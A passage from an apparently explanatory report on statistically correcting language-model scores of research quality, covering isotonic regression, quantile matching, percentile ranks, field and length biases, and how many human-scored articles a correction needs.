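2. The third, 3, is above 1.75, so it stays.
3. The fourth, 2.5, is below 3. We pool these two, and both become 2.75. This is still above 1.75, so we don't need to go back any further.
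4. The fifth, 4, is above 2.75, so it stays.

The corrected scores are 1.75, 1.75, 2.75, 2.75 and 4.

When a new pool's average is lower than the previous pool's, we merge the two. If the experts had given the third and fourth articles 2 and 1, their average of 1.5 would be lower than the previous pool's 1.75. All four articles would then share the average of their human scores, 1.625.

To correct a new article's score, we look up its raw score on the fitted steps. A raw score of 3.1 falls between two steps, and drawing a straight line between them gives a corrected score of 2.25. A raw score above 3.6 is corrected to 4, because isotonic regression never goes beyond the highest value fitted to the calibration set. This keeps corrected scores on the scale, but if the calibration set has no outstanding articles, no new article can get an outstanding corrected score.

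If the model gives only whole numbers, isotonic regression is even simpler. We average the human scores of all the articles the model gave a 2, then of those it gave a 3, and so on. If the averages rise with the raw score, we use them as the corrected scores.

### What pooling does to the mean and the spread

Pooling replaces scores with their average, which leaves their total unchanged. The five human scores add up to 13, and so do the five corrected scores. Isotonic regression therefore removes the offset exactly on the calibration set.

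Landesberg and Narayan rely on this property, which they call mean-preserving, to estimate the average quality of chatbots. They had a cheap model score five chatbots' answers to 4,961 prompts and used GPT-5's scores, not human ones, as the reference. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from the raw scores contained the chatbot's true average, because the intervals were narrow and centered too far from it. After the correction, and with a method that allowed for uncertainty in the correction itself, about 95% of the intervals contained the true average.

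The guarantee covers only the kind of material in the calibration set. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the correction on one chatbot's answers. It worked for three of the others, but the corrected scores for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot were still too high.

They also recommend a two-stage version. The first stage uses a flexible curve to predict the reference score from the raw score and the length of the answer. The second ranks the answers by that prediction and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. Two answers with the same raw score can then get different corrected scores if one is much longer. The two-stage version improved the ranking of the chatbots because the cheap model tended to favour long answers. The same approach could use the length of an abstract, although the evidence that ChatGPT gives long abstracts higher scores is mixed.

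Pooling also narrows the spread of the scores. The squared distances of the five human scores from their mean add up to 3.70. For the corrected scores the total is 3.45, and the difference of 0.25 equals the squared error that remains. The two are always equal because each corrected score is an average of human scores. The less the model's order agrees with the experts', the more scores isotonic regression pools, and the closer together the corrected scores become.

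### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives each article the human score that stands at the same percentile as its raw score:

corrected score = human score at percentile p, where p is the percentile of the raw score

The human scores for the five articles, from lowest to highest, are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The article with the lowest raw score gets 1.5, the article with the next lowest gets 2, and so on.

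The method comes from educational testing, where it is called equipercentile equating. Suppose two groups of similar ability take different versions of an exam, and 70% of the first group score below 62 while 70% of the second score below 58. Examiners treat a 62 on the first version as equivalent to a 58 on the second. Subasic and colleagues adapted the method for language models and credit it to Kolen and Brennan's textbook on test equating.

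The table compares the results with the raw scores and the least-squares line, which for these articles is 2.5 × raw score − 5.4.

| | Human score | Raw score | Line | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Article 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Article 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Article 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
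| Article 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total squared error | – | 3.90 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Different scores | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Isotonic regression has a quarter of the squared error of quantile matching, but it leaves two pairs of articles tied. Quantile matching reproduces the experts' spread exactly and creates no ties here, but it is off by half a point on four articles because it keeps the model's order even where the experts disagreed with it.

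The error of isotonic regression is misleadingly low because we measured it on the same articles we used to fit it. If we fit the correction without article 5, the highest score it can give is 2.75, so article 5 would get 2.75 instead of 4, a squared error of 1.56. A line fitted on the same four articles would give it 3.0, which is also poor but slightly closer.

Isotonic regression is the curved counterpart of least-squares regression, and both estimate the score that experts would give each article. Quantile matching is the curved counterpart of linear equating, and both make the distribution of scores resemble that of the experts' scores. If the scores from either of these last two methods correlate with the human scores at less than 0.5, giving every article the human mean would be more accurate.

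### Matching without pairs

Quantile matching doesn't use the pairing between human scores and articles. Suppose the experts had given the same five scores in the opposite order, with a 4 for the article the model ranked last and a 2 for the one it ranked first. Quantile matching would still return 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, and its squared error would rise from 1 to 13. Isotonic regression would pool all five articles and give each a 2.6, which would be useless for ranking but would show that the model's scores were no guide to quality.

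A stepwise transformation is useful when nobody has scores for individual articles, because it needs only the share of articles at each score. If a field's published REF results show 30% of outputs at 4*, 50% at 3* and 20% at 2*, we can give a 4 to the top 30% of articles by the model's raw score, a 3 to the next 50% and a 2 to the rest.

Tied raw scores can make the correction increase the error. Suppose a model gives 80% of the articles in this field a 3 and the other 20% a 4. Its mean is 3.2, and the experts' mean is 3.1. The formula that Subasic and colleagues give uses the share of scores at or below each raw score, which puts a 3 at the 80th percentile. The human score at that percentile is a 4, so every article in the field would get a 4, and the offset would grow from 0.1 to 0.9.

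If we place tied articles at the middle of the range they occupy, a 3 is at the 40th percentile and remains a 3. This avoids the error but doesn't improve the scores. Averaging repeated replies before quantile matching is more useful because it breaks many of the ties.

### Percentile ranks

Quantile matching converts a raw score to a percentile and then converts the percentile to a human score. If we have no human scores at all, we can stop after the first step:

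percentile rank = 100 × (articles with a lower raw score + half of those with the same raw score, including this one) / number of articles

The five articles above get percentile ranks of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Adding half a point to every raw score (an offset) or squeezing the scores into half the range (compression) would not change these ranks, so we can compare ranks from two models that use the scale differently.

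However, percentile ranks don't show absolute quality. If one department's articles all deserve a 4* and another's all deserve a 2*, ranking each department separately will still spread its articles from the bottom to the top of the scale.

Percentile ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If half of a model's average scores fall between 2.95 and 3.05, that tenth of a point covers 50 percentile points. Two articles with nearly identical scores can then get very different percentile ranks, even though another set of replies from the model might reverse their order.

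### A benchmark of 17 corrections

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 ways of correcting a language model's scores. They used five datasets of texts that people had graded from 1 to 5, none of which contains research papers. Four consist mainly of chatbot replies, and the fifth, SummEval, of summaries of news articles. GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B scored the texts, producing 62,621 scores in total.

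For each combination of dataset, model and quality being graded, the researchers set aside 30% of the items for testing. They fitted some corrections once, on all the remaining items, and updated others as each new human score arrived. The table shows the median result across the combinations for eight of the methods. We calculated the approximate figures for uncorrected scores from the improvements that Subasic and colleagues report.

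| Correction | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Average of nearest examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with score probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Neural network, based on Morandi's | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% |
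| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling (an S-shaped curve) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Median scaling (stretching around the median) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

The method with the smallest absolute error finds the calibration items whose raw scores are closest to the new item's and averages their human scores, giving closer items more weight. Subasic and colleagues call it "few-shot exemplar", but it doesn't put any examples in the prompt.

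The probability-based version of quantile matching uses the model's probability for every possible score, as Thelwall and Yang's weighting does. It converts each possible score separately and then averages the results. This version matched the human distribution most closely, with an earth mover's distance about a third smaller than for the raw scores.

Correcting the scores at all reduced the typical error much more than choosing a curve over a line. Linear regression reduced it by about 0.22 points, and the best method by only another 0.03. Platt scaling, which is curved, did worse than the line. The choice mattered more for the distribution of scores, where quantile matching was clearly better than linear regression, and isotonic regression was slightly worse than no correction. We would expect this of isotonic regression because it averages human scores, which pulls the corrected scores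 together.

The comparison is a little unfair to isotonic regression. It minimises squared error, which the benchmark doesn't report. The results for the streaming methods also appear to come from the best point in each stream, chosen using the test items, while isotonic regression was fitted only once. When Subasic and colleagues averaged quantile matching's error over the whole stream, it was still slightly lower than that of the best method fitted once (0.61 compared with 0.63).

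Subasic and colleagues cite a study of emotion labels by Inoshita and colleagues in which isotonic regression matched the distribution of human labels best.

None of the corrections made the models better at ranking. The median Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is expected for quantile matching and isotonic regression, which can create ties but can't put a lower raw score above a higher one. But the median was the same for methods that can reorder the items.

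Correction brought some weaker models close to stronger ones. GPT-OSS-20B's typical error was about 0.14 points larger than GPT-5's before correction and 0.02 points larger afterwards, averaged over all the methods. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from how it used the scoring scale. But the gap between GPT-5 and the very small Qwen3.5-2B grew after correction.

No method worked well on the BiGGen Bench dataset, however much calibration data it had. BiGGen Bench tests nine abilities and has a separate scoring guide for each task, so a 3 from the model can mean different things on different tasks. A single curve averages over all these meanings. Subasic and colleagues conclude that how uniform the task is matters more than the method, the model or the amount of data, and they recommend fitting a separate correction for each scoring guide.

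Research assessment may have the same problem. Qin and colleagues' linear correction left large errors in some areas of machine learning, and a single curve for all areas could do the same. A separate curve for each field might help, but each curve would need its own scored articles. In the benchmark, the error after 200 human scores was typically 5% to 6% above the lowest error the same method reached on the same data.

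The methods could also rank differently for research papers. Human reviewers of conference papers agree only weakly, and a low correlation harms quantile matching more than isotonic regression.

### Correcting models that were too strict

Isotonic regression can also raise scores. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used it in a study of diagnoses at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists made their own diagnoses for 300 patients. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then gave scores from 1 to 5 to diagnoses by ten language models and the hospital's own doctors, comparing each with the panel's.

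The three models scored the diagnoses about one point lower than the panels did, according to Bassett and colleagues. A companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap may have been smaller. It reports averages of 3.0 to 3.7 for the human panels and 2.5 to 3.3 for the models, depending on the quality scored. The models rarely gave a 5. They may have been strict because they were given the panel's answer and could mark every departure from it, whereas a model grading a research paper has no correct answer to compare it with.

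The models were better at ranking the work than at matching the panels' scores. For the accuracy of the diagnosis, their average score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the panels' scores but a kappa of only 0.44. Isotonic regression is promising here because it can correct the models' scores without reversing their order.

Bassett and colleagues used 330 panel scores to fit the correction. They fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of the three models and each of the four qualities scored: the diagnosis, the list of other possible conditions, the reasoning and the patient's safety. The table shows the effect on a weighted average that leaves out the reasoning, which the hospital's doctors had not recorded.

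| Source of the diagnoses | Raw score | Corrected score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 3.96 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.87 | 3.76 | 0.89 |
| Hospital doctors | 2.50 | 3.57 | 1.07 |

The correction raised the lowest scores most, so the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the maximum score of 5, since a correction that raises every score can't raise any above it. But the averages are well below 5, and pooling would have narrowed the differences even on a scale with no maximum. The rank correlations between the models and the panels were between 0.52 and 0.68, so each corrected score averages over diagnoses that the panels had scored quite differently.

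The narrower spread makes dangerous diagnoses harder to find. The raw weighted average was below 2 for 22% of the hospital doctors' 300 diagnoses. After the correction, only 5 were below 2.5. The panels had given low marks for safety much more often. Rouillard and colleagues' error rates imply that the panels gave a safety score of 1 or 2 to about 95 of the 330 diagnoses in the calibration set. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the weighted average also covers other qualities and most of the diagnoses in the calibration set came from language models. Still, the corrected scores are better suited to comparing averages than to counting the worst cases. A university that used isotonic regression to count its 1* and 4* articles would probably find too few of both.

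Rouillard and colleagues report that, on every measure, the corrected scores agreed with the panels' scores at least as well as a second human panel's did. The second panel scored only 30 diagnoses, so this comparison is much less certain than the correction itself.

### When isotonic regression leaves one score

Isotonic regression can also remove nearly all the information in a model's scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to ten language models that scored summaries for completeness and chatbot answers for support from their sources. They fitted a separate correction for each model and dataset, then combined the corrected scores with a system that chooses the most reliable models for each item.

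The correction had a small overall effect. Kendall's tau between the combined scores and human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for summaries and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for answers. Tau changed more for some individual models. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tau fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s that were lower than the human scores.

On one set of chatbot answers, the correction gave every answer the same score for five of the ten models, so Li and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for those models. Four of the five had agreed only weakly with the human scores before the correction, so their raw scores may have held little information. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had a tau of 0.32 before the correction, and its scores may have become identical because of rounding. The answers had only three possible grades, and if the human scores average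 1.6 at one raw score and 1.9 at another, both round to 2. Keeping the decimals would have kept the two groups apart.

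## Which corrections keep the ranking, and which change it?

A strictly increasing transformation always gives a higher raw score a higher corrected score, so it keeps the articles in the same order. Linear transformations with a positive slope are strictly increasing, and so are curves that never flatten or turn down. Steps, rounding and upper limits can change the ranking by creating ties. Separate corrections for each field, and corrections that allow for length or style, can put an article with a lower raw score above one with a higher raw score.

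### Why an increasing formula keeps every rank

Let f be a strictly increasing transformation. For any two articles with raw scores m₁ and m₂:

m₁ < m₂ exactly when f(m₁) < f(m₂)

Equal raw scores also stay equal, so an article that ranked seventh before the correction still ranks seventh. Spearman's rho stays the same because it uses only the ranks. Kendall's tau-b doesn't change either, because every pair of articles keeps its order or stays tied.

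If a study reports that an increasing correction improved the rank correlation, something else must have changed too, such as the rounding or the set of articles.

A regression line keeps the ranking only if its slope is positive. In Clinical Medicine, Thelwall and Yaghi found a correlation of −0.12 between ChatGPT's article scores and departmental averages. A line fitted to those articles would probably slope downwards and reverse ChatGPT's ranking. When they kept the headings in the abstracts, such as "Aim" and "Methods", the correlation was −0.035, which is so close to zero that neither ChatGPT's ranking nor its reverse is much use.

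### Ties from steps, rounding and upper limits

Isotonic regression gives some articles the same corrected score, which can raise or lower the rank correlation. In the earlier example, the experts gave five articles 2, 1.5, 3, 2.5 and 4, in order of raw score, and the corrected scores were 1.75, 1.75, 2.75, 2.75 and 4. Rho rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and tau-b from 0.60 to 0.89, because the two ties replace the only two pairs that the model had in the wrong order. But we used the experts' scores to decide which articles to tie. On new articles, the same correction would also tie pairs that the model had in the right order.

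Rounding can tie articles that the experts scored differently. The five articles from the start have reference scores of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 and raw scores of 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5. Thelwall's formula for GPT-4o, 2.05 × raw score − 3.40, turns the raw scores into 2.14, 2.55, 2.75, 3.16 and 3.78, which keeps them in the experts' order. Rounding these to whole grades gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which lowers rho from 1 to 0.89 and tau-b from 1 to 0.84.

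Rounding also makes tiny differences look large. Suppose an article gets a 3 in 20 of 30 replies and a 4 in the other 10. The formula corrects its average of 3.33 to 3.43, which rounds to 3. If one of the 3s had been a 4, the corrected score would be 3.502, which rounds to 4.

However, Thelwall found that rounding the corrected scores barely changed the mean absolute error for most combinations of model and text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with titles and abstracts, the error even fell, from 0.51 to 0.45. Rounding can reduce the error when many of the human scores are whole numbers.

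Capping corrected scores at 4 ties the highest-scoring articles. Thelwall's formula gives more than 4 for any raw score above 3.61, since (4 + 3.40) / 2.05 = 3.61. For example, raw scores of 3.65 and 3.95 become 4.08 and 4.70, and cutting both to 4 loses their order. Similarly, a minimum of 1 turns every raw score below 2.15 into a 1.

Lowering any corrected score above 4, such as 4.7, to 4 brings it closer to the human score, because no human score is above 4. The simplest way to preserve the ranking is to order the articles by their scores before any rounding or limits, and apply the limits only when reporting grades.

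### Averages for departments

Keeping the order of articles doesn't guarantee the same order of departmental averages. Suppose one department has two articles with scores of 3 and 3, and another has scores of 2 and 3.8. The averages are 3.0 and 2.9, so the first department is ahead. Now we square every score, which keeps all the articles in order:

- If we average first and then square, the departments get 9.00 and 8.41, and the first is still ahead.
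- If we square first and then average, they get 9.00 and 9.22, and the second is ahead.

Squaring the scores stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom, so it favours a department with one excellent and one weak article over a department with two good ones. A curve that flattens towards the top would favour the second department.

Linear transformations are safe because averaging and correcting can happen in either order:

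average of (a + c × raw score) = a + c × (average raw score)

If c is positive, the department with the higher average before correction also has the higher average afterwards. But an upper limit makes a linear transformation nonlinear. The table applies Thelwall's formula to two invented departments with two articles each.

| Scores | Department X | Department Y | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
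| Raw | 3.30 and 3.30, average 3.30 | 2.90 and 3.80, average 3.35 | Y |
| Corrected | 3.37 and 3.37, average 3.37 | 2.55 and 4.39, average 3.47 | Y |
| Corrected, then cut off at 4 | 3.37 and 3.37, average 3.37 | 2.55 and 4.00, average 3.27 | X |
| Corrected, then rounded | 3 and 3, average 3.0 | 3 and 4, average 3.5 | Y |

The upper limit lowers the score of Department Y's better article by 0.39 points, which is enough to put Y behind Department X. Rounding puts Y ahead again, mainly because its weaker article goes up from 2.55 to 3 while both of X's articles are rounded down.

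A curve can also correct the order of departments when the raw averages are misleading. In the earlier example of a model that overrated weak articles most, articles with raw scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 had average human scores of 2.0, 2.4 and 3.9. A department with articles at 3.0 and 3.8 has the same raw average as one with two articles at 3.4. After we correct each article's score, the first department averages 2.95 and the second 2.40. Averaging first and then applying the curve would give both departments 2.40. A curve fitted to individual articles should therefore be used to correct their scores before we average them.

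We can check whether the choice of curve could change which of two departments ranks higher. If they have the same number of articles, we list each department's scores from highest to lowest and compare them place by place. If one department scores at least as high in every place, no increasing curve can rank it below the other. Departments X and Y fail this test because Y has both the best article and the worst. For departments of different sizes, we compare the scores at each percentile instead.

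Economists have the same problem with surveys that ask people to rate their happiness. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) cites work by Schröder and Yitzhaki on when an increasing transformation of the answers can reverse the order of two groups' averages. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) proposes that researchers routinely report whether this could happen. In its analysis of how Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10, no increasing transformation could reverse the sign of the difference associated with unemployment. But a slight transformation was enough to make the difference between white and other respondents statistically insignificant.

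### Where the bias differs between fields

A single formula for all fields corrects a raw score of 3.2 to the same value in medicine as in music. If the model scores medicine higher than music for work of the same quality, the formula does not remove that advantage and can enlarge it. For example, a slope of 2.05 turns an unfair advantage of 0.2 points into one of 0.41.

The size of the bias seems to vary between fields. ChatGPT 4o-mini's article scores were too high mainly in the health and natural sciences, and too low in architecture and sport. Thelwall and Yaghi also found them too high in a few other fields, including geography, archaeology, history and theology. They suggest that ChatGPT may prefer the definite findings of quantitative research, especially when deciding whether to give the top score. This would explain high scores in physics better than in history or theology.

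Scores for reports on the effects of research differ more clearly by field. Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT gave the highest scores in health and life sciences, followed by engineering and physical sciences, then social sciences. Every arts and humanities field scored lower than every other field. Even when ChatGPT had strict instructions and could give half points, the average was 3.98 in Clinical Medicine, almost the maximum, compared with 3.35 in the field that covers music, drama, dance and film.

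Some of these differences match the experts' judgements. The fields' average ChatGPT scores correlated at 0.469 with their average REF scores, so ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to fields that the panels scored higher. Kousha and Thelwall also think it plausible that medical research often has more serious consequences than research in the performing arts, though they call this a philosophical question.

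Correlations within each field can't reveal whether a model scores a whole field too high, because adding half a point to every article's score leaves the field's correlation unchanged. A model can therefore rank articles well within every field but badly across fields. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, calculated correlations of this kind between scores from three versions of ChatGPT and departmental averages.

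The bias can also vary within a field. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* split its life science articles into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and compared the words in their titles and abstracts. With GPT-OSS-120B's scores, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% of the higher-scoring articles and 5.3% of the lower-scoring ones. Research on genes and cells also tended to score higher than research involving patients or students. Some of these differences remained within individual journals, so differences in how selective journals are can't fully explain them.

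Experts also tend to give lower scores to surveys and to clinical research with patients, so these patterns don't prove that the model is biased. The differences between the study's two models are stronger evidence. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses, while Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials. They can't both match the experts, so at least one has a topic bias, but we can't tell which without human scores. A correction for the whole of biology would apply the same formula to virus research and survey research, so it wouldn't remove such a bias.

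### One correction or one for each field?

Suppose a model scores equal numbers of articles in biology and history. The experts' averages are 3.2 in biology and 2.8 in history, while the model's are 3.6 and 2.8. The experts do think the biology articles are better, but the model doubles the difference. We could correct the scores in three ways:

- Subtract 0.2 from every score, so that the overall average is right.
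- Subtract 0.4 in biology and nothing in history, so that each field has its own human average.
- Subtract 0.6 in biology and add 0.2 in history, so that both fields average 3.0.

| Article | Raw score | One correction for both fields | Each field at its own human average | Both fields at the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| History, first article | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
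| History, second article | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Correcting each field separately puts the first history article ahead of the biology article, although its raw score is lower. Giving both fields the same average also puts the second history article ahead. None of the three corrections changes the order within a field, so the choice of correction affects the ranking only when we compare articles or departments from different fields.

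Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each article's score by the average for its field and year, as researchers do with citation counts. ChatGPT's average scores differed widely between the 26 fields in their study, with biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics at the top and veterinary science near the bottom. In 101 of 104 comparisons, a field's average was also higher than it had been five years earlier. Changes in abstract length or in the first authors' countries didn't explain the rise.

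Kousha and Thelwall point out that if each field is scaled separately to the same average, the corrected scores can't show that one field did better than another. REF panels do give some fields higher average scores than others, and those differences may change from one REF to the next. Dividing by the average for each year would also remove any real improvement in research from the scores.

Which error is worse depends on how well the model's field averages match the experts'. After we remove the overall offset, keeping the model's field differences gives more accurate field averages than erasing them only if:

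SD of the model's field averages < 2 × r × SD of the experts' field averages

where r is the correlation between the two sets of averages. With the correlation of 0.469 for the impact reports, the model's field averages would have to vary less than 0.94 times as much as the experts'. In the biology and history example, the two approaches are equally bad, with each field's average wrong by 0.2.

Dividing by the field average has another problem, because REF grades, unlike citation counts, have no meaningful zero. Suppose a biology article has a raw score of 4.0 and a history article has 3.1, and the field averages are again 3.6 and 2.8. The ratios are 1.111 and 1.107, so the biology article is just ahead. If we relabelled the four grades as 0 to 3, the ratios would be 1.154 and 1.167, and the history article would be ahead. Subtracting the field average avoids this because the differences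 are 0.4 and 0.3 with either set of labels.

If we know the experts' average score for each field, we can correct the model's bias without erasing real differences between fields. Thelwall and Mohammadi adjusted Thelwall's own scores this way, to bring each field's average close to the REF's. We could do the same with a model's scores, since the REF publishes enough data to calculate these averages.

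This assumes that the panels' standards are comparable. Kousha and Thelwall cite research that found scoring standards differed between panels in an earlier UK assessment. If one panel was harsher than another, matching its average would build that harshness into the corrected scores. Those scores could still be used to predict what the panels would award, but the correction wouldn't make them fair across fields.

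Correcting each field separately also requires more data. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and we have 25 scored articles in a field, the estimated offset for that field has a standard error of 0.12. For small fields, Morandi's method of fitting related lines together would be safer.

### Adjusting for length or style

A correction can also use other features of the text. Suppose we find that a model overrates articles with complex abstracts, and we add a penalty for each year of schooling above 16 that the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level says a reader needs:

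corrected score = 2 × raw score − 3.2 − 0.05 × (grade level − 16)

An article with a raw score of 3.2 and a grade level of 19 gets a corrected score of 3.05. Another with a raw score of 3.1 and a grade level of 14 gets 3.10, so the order is reversed. This change is deliberate, unlike a tie caused by rounding. If the model does overrate complex writing, the new order should be closer to the experts'.

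The best-known correction of this kind comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline chatbot and scores the chatbot by its win rate. Because the judging model tends to prefer longer answers, a chatbot can raise its win rate by writing more. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction, which fits a logistic regression for each chatbot to predict the judge's preferences from the question, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long.

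*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that controlling for answer length raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Companies' private models generally moved up the ranking because their answers were often shorter. An increasing transformation of the win rates could not have produced this improvement, because it would have left the ranking unchanged.

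But removing the effect of length can make the results worse if people have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared three versions of GPT-4's answers with human preferences.

| Version of the answers | Human win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
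| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The three uncorrected win rates were 3 to 5 points too high but in the right order. Length control moved them all further from the human figures and put the detailed answers above the better ones. The concise answers gained most, although people seldom preferred them. This correction treats length as irrelevant to quality, but a longer answer may contain more useful information.

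Abstract length raises the same difficulty, because better journals may allow longer abstracts. In environmental science, Thelwall and Kurt found a correlation of 0.451 between abstract length and ChatGPT's score when they compared journals, but an average of 0.169 within journals. In energy research, the corresponding figures were 0.434 and 0.108. A penalty for length might therefore mainly lower the scores of good articles. Thelwall and Kurt leave open whether such a correction would ever be appropriate.

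A single penalty for length would also shift scores in the wrong direction in some fields. Kousha and Thelwall found that longer abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in history (a correlation of 0.218) and philosophy (0.214), but lower scores in biological sciences (−0.188) and clinical medicine. A penalty would increase any bias against long abstracts in the last two fields.

The case for penalising complex language is a little stronger, because in many fields complexity was more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to human scores. A penalty would also reduce authors' incentive to write less clearly to impress a model. Kousha and Thelwall accept that a penalty could solve the problem in theory, but warn that it might interfere undesirably with the evaluation and be hard to agree on. They suggest telling the model to ignore language style, or using models trained only on relevant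 academic texts, but they did not test either suggestion.

We could set the penalty by fitting a regression that predicts human scores from the raw score and the feature. This is better than guessing, because the regression removes only the part of the feature's effect that isn't reflected in human scores. However, a regression can use anything that predicts human scores, whether or not it is fair. Kousha and Thelwall also cite evidence that some universities benefited from a "halo effect" in the earlier UK assessment because of their reputations. If we included the university's name, the regression might add points for a famous one, which could make the predictions more accurate while copying the human bias.

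A feature-based correction is easiest to justify when human scores for individual articles show that the model overrates the feature, when the effect has the same sign in every field where we apply the correction, and when the feature isn't itself a sign of good research. The evidence for abstract length doesn't meet these conditions. The evidence for complexity comes closer, but it is correlational, and technical subjects may need complex language.

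Even a well-founded penalty can affect groups of authors unequally. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* examined 89,744 REF articles without showing ChatGPT the authors' names. In 23 of the 34 fields, ChatGPT's ranking was more favourable than the REF's to articles with male first authors. The differences were generally small, and only 11 of the 23 were statistically significant. The departmental averages may have caused part of the difference.

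Complex writing doesn't explain the men's advantage. In 20 of the 34 fields, including most of the social sciences, arts and humanities, articles with female first authors had more complex abstracts. In those fields, a penalty for complexity would on average take more points from women's articles than from men's.

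## Does a correction hold for new work, and is it accurate enough to act on?

A correction usually works better on the articles we fitted it to than on new ones, because it partly fits chance errors in the original articles' scores. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is worst with flexible corrections.

Suppose human scores rise with raw scores along a straight line, and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. A line fitted to 50 articles will have a mean squared error of about 0.35 on those articles and 0.37 on new ones. If we instead sort the 50 articles by raw score into ten groups of five, and correct each article's score to its group's average human score, the error is lower than the line's on the same articles, at about 0.29, but higher on new ones, at about 0.43.

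Even with few scored articles, we can test a correction on articles we didn't use to fit it. We split the articles into five parts, fit the correction on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set once.

We can't fit a correction with the human scores we keep for testing it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats human scores as a limited supply to be divided between these two uses. Adding another model to a panel can add information, but we then need more human scores to work out how to combine the models and to check the result.

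A small test set also gives an unreliable answer. When Rangel and Davalos measured models' agreement with human raters on 50 school essays, the 95% interval for kappa typically extended 0.18 above and below the estimate.

### How many scored articles are enough?

If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 and we have human scores for 50 articles, the standard error of the estimated offset is:

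0.7 / √50 = 0.10

The true offset is probably within 0.2 of the estimate, so if we measure 0.24, it could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.43. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many articles, so we would need 200 for a standard error of 0.05.

The slope of a regression line is harder to estimate when the model compresses its scores. In the earlier invented example, the raw scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the slope was 1.8. With 50 articles, the slope's standard error would be 0.6 / (0.25 × √50) = 0.34, so the true slope could easily be 1.2 or 2.4. Doubling the spread of the raw scores would halve the standard error.

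Thelwall's advice to score at least 50 articles is therefore a bare minimum. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 items to fit a line and at least 1,000 to train a neural network, but this advice comes from the test with a simulated judge, whose scores followed the reference scores much more closely than language models' scores for research papers do. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, estimating an offset with the same precision would take about twice as many items.

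Isotonic regression needs more data than fitting a straight line does. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 items because it tends to overfit (scikit-learn's *Calibration of predicted probabilities*). This advice concerns yes-or-no outcomes, which carry less information than graded scores, so a few hundred graded articles might be enough.

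Subasic and colleagues' benchmark of 17 corrections suggests that much less data may be enough. For the methods they fitted only once, ten times as much calibration data reduced the typical error by just 4.3%. They also tested when to stop collecting human scores. Stopping after 100 scores left the error about 9% above the lowest it reached on the same data, and stopping after 200 did better. Five rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling did worse than either fixed number, so choosing the number in advance is safer.

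These results are consistent with the standard errors above, because the benchmark measures errors on single items. If a single corrected score is typically wrong by 0.7, an uncertainty of 0.10 in the offset raises the error only to 0.71. The same 0.10 matters much more for the average of a large group of articles, where the individual errors mostly cancel. Fifty scored articles may be enough to correct single scores about as well as a linear correction can, but too few to tell whether a university's average is 3.1 or 3.2.

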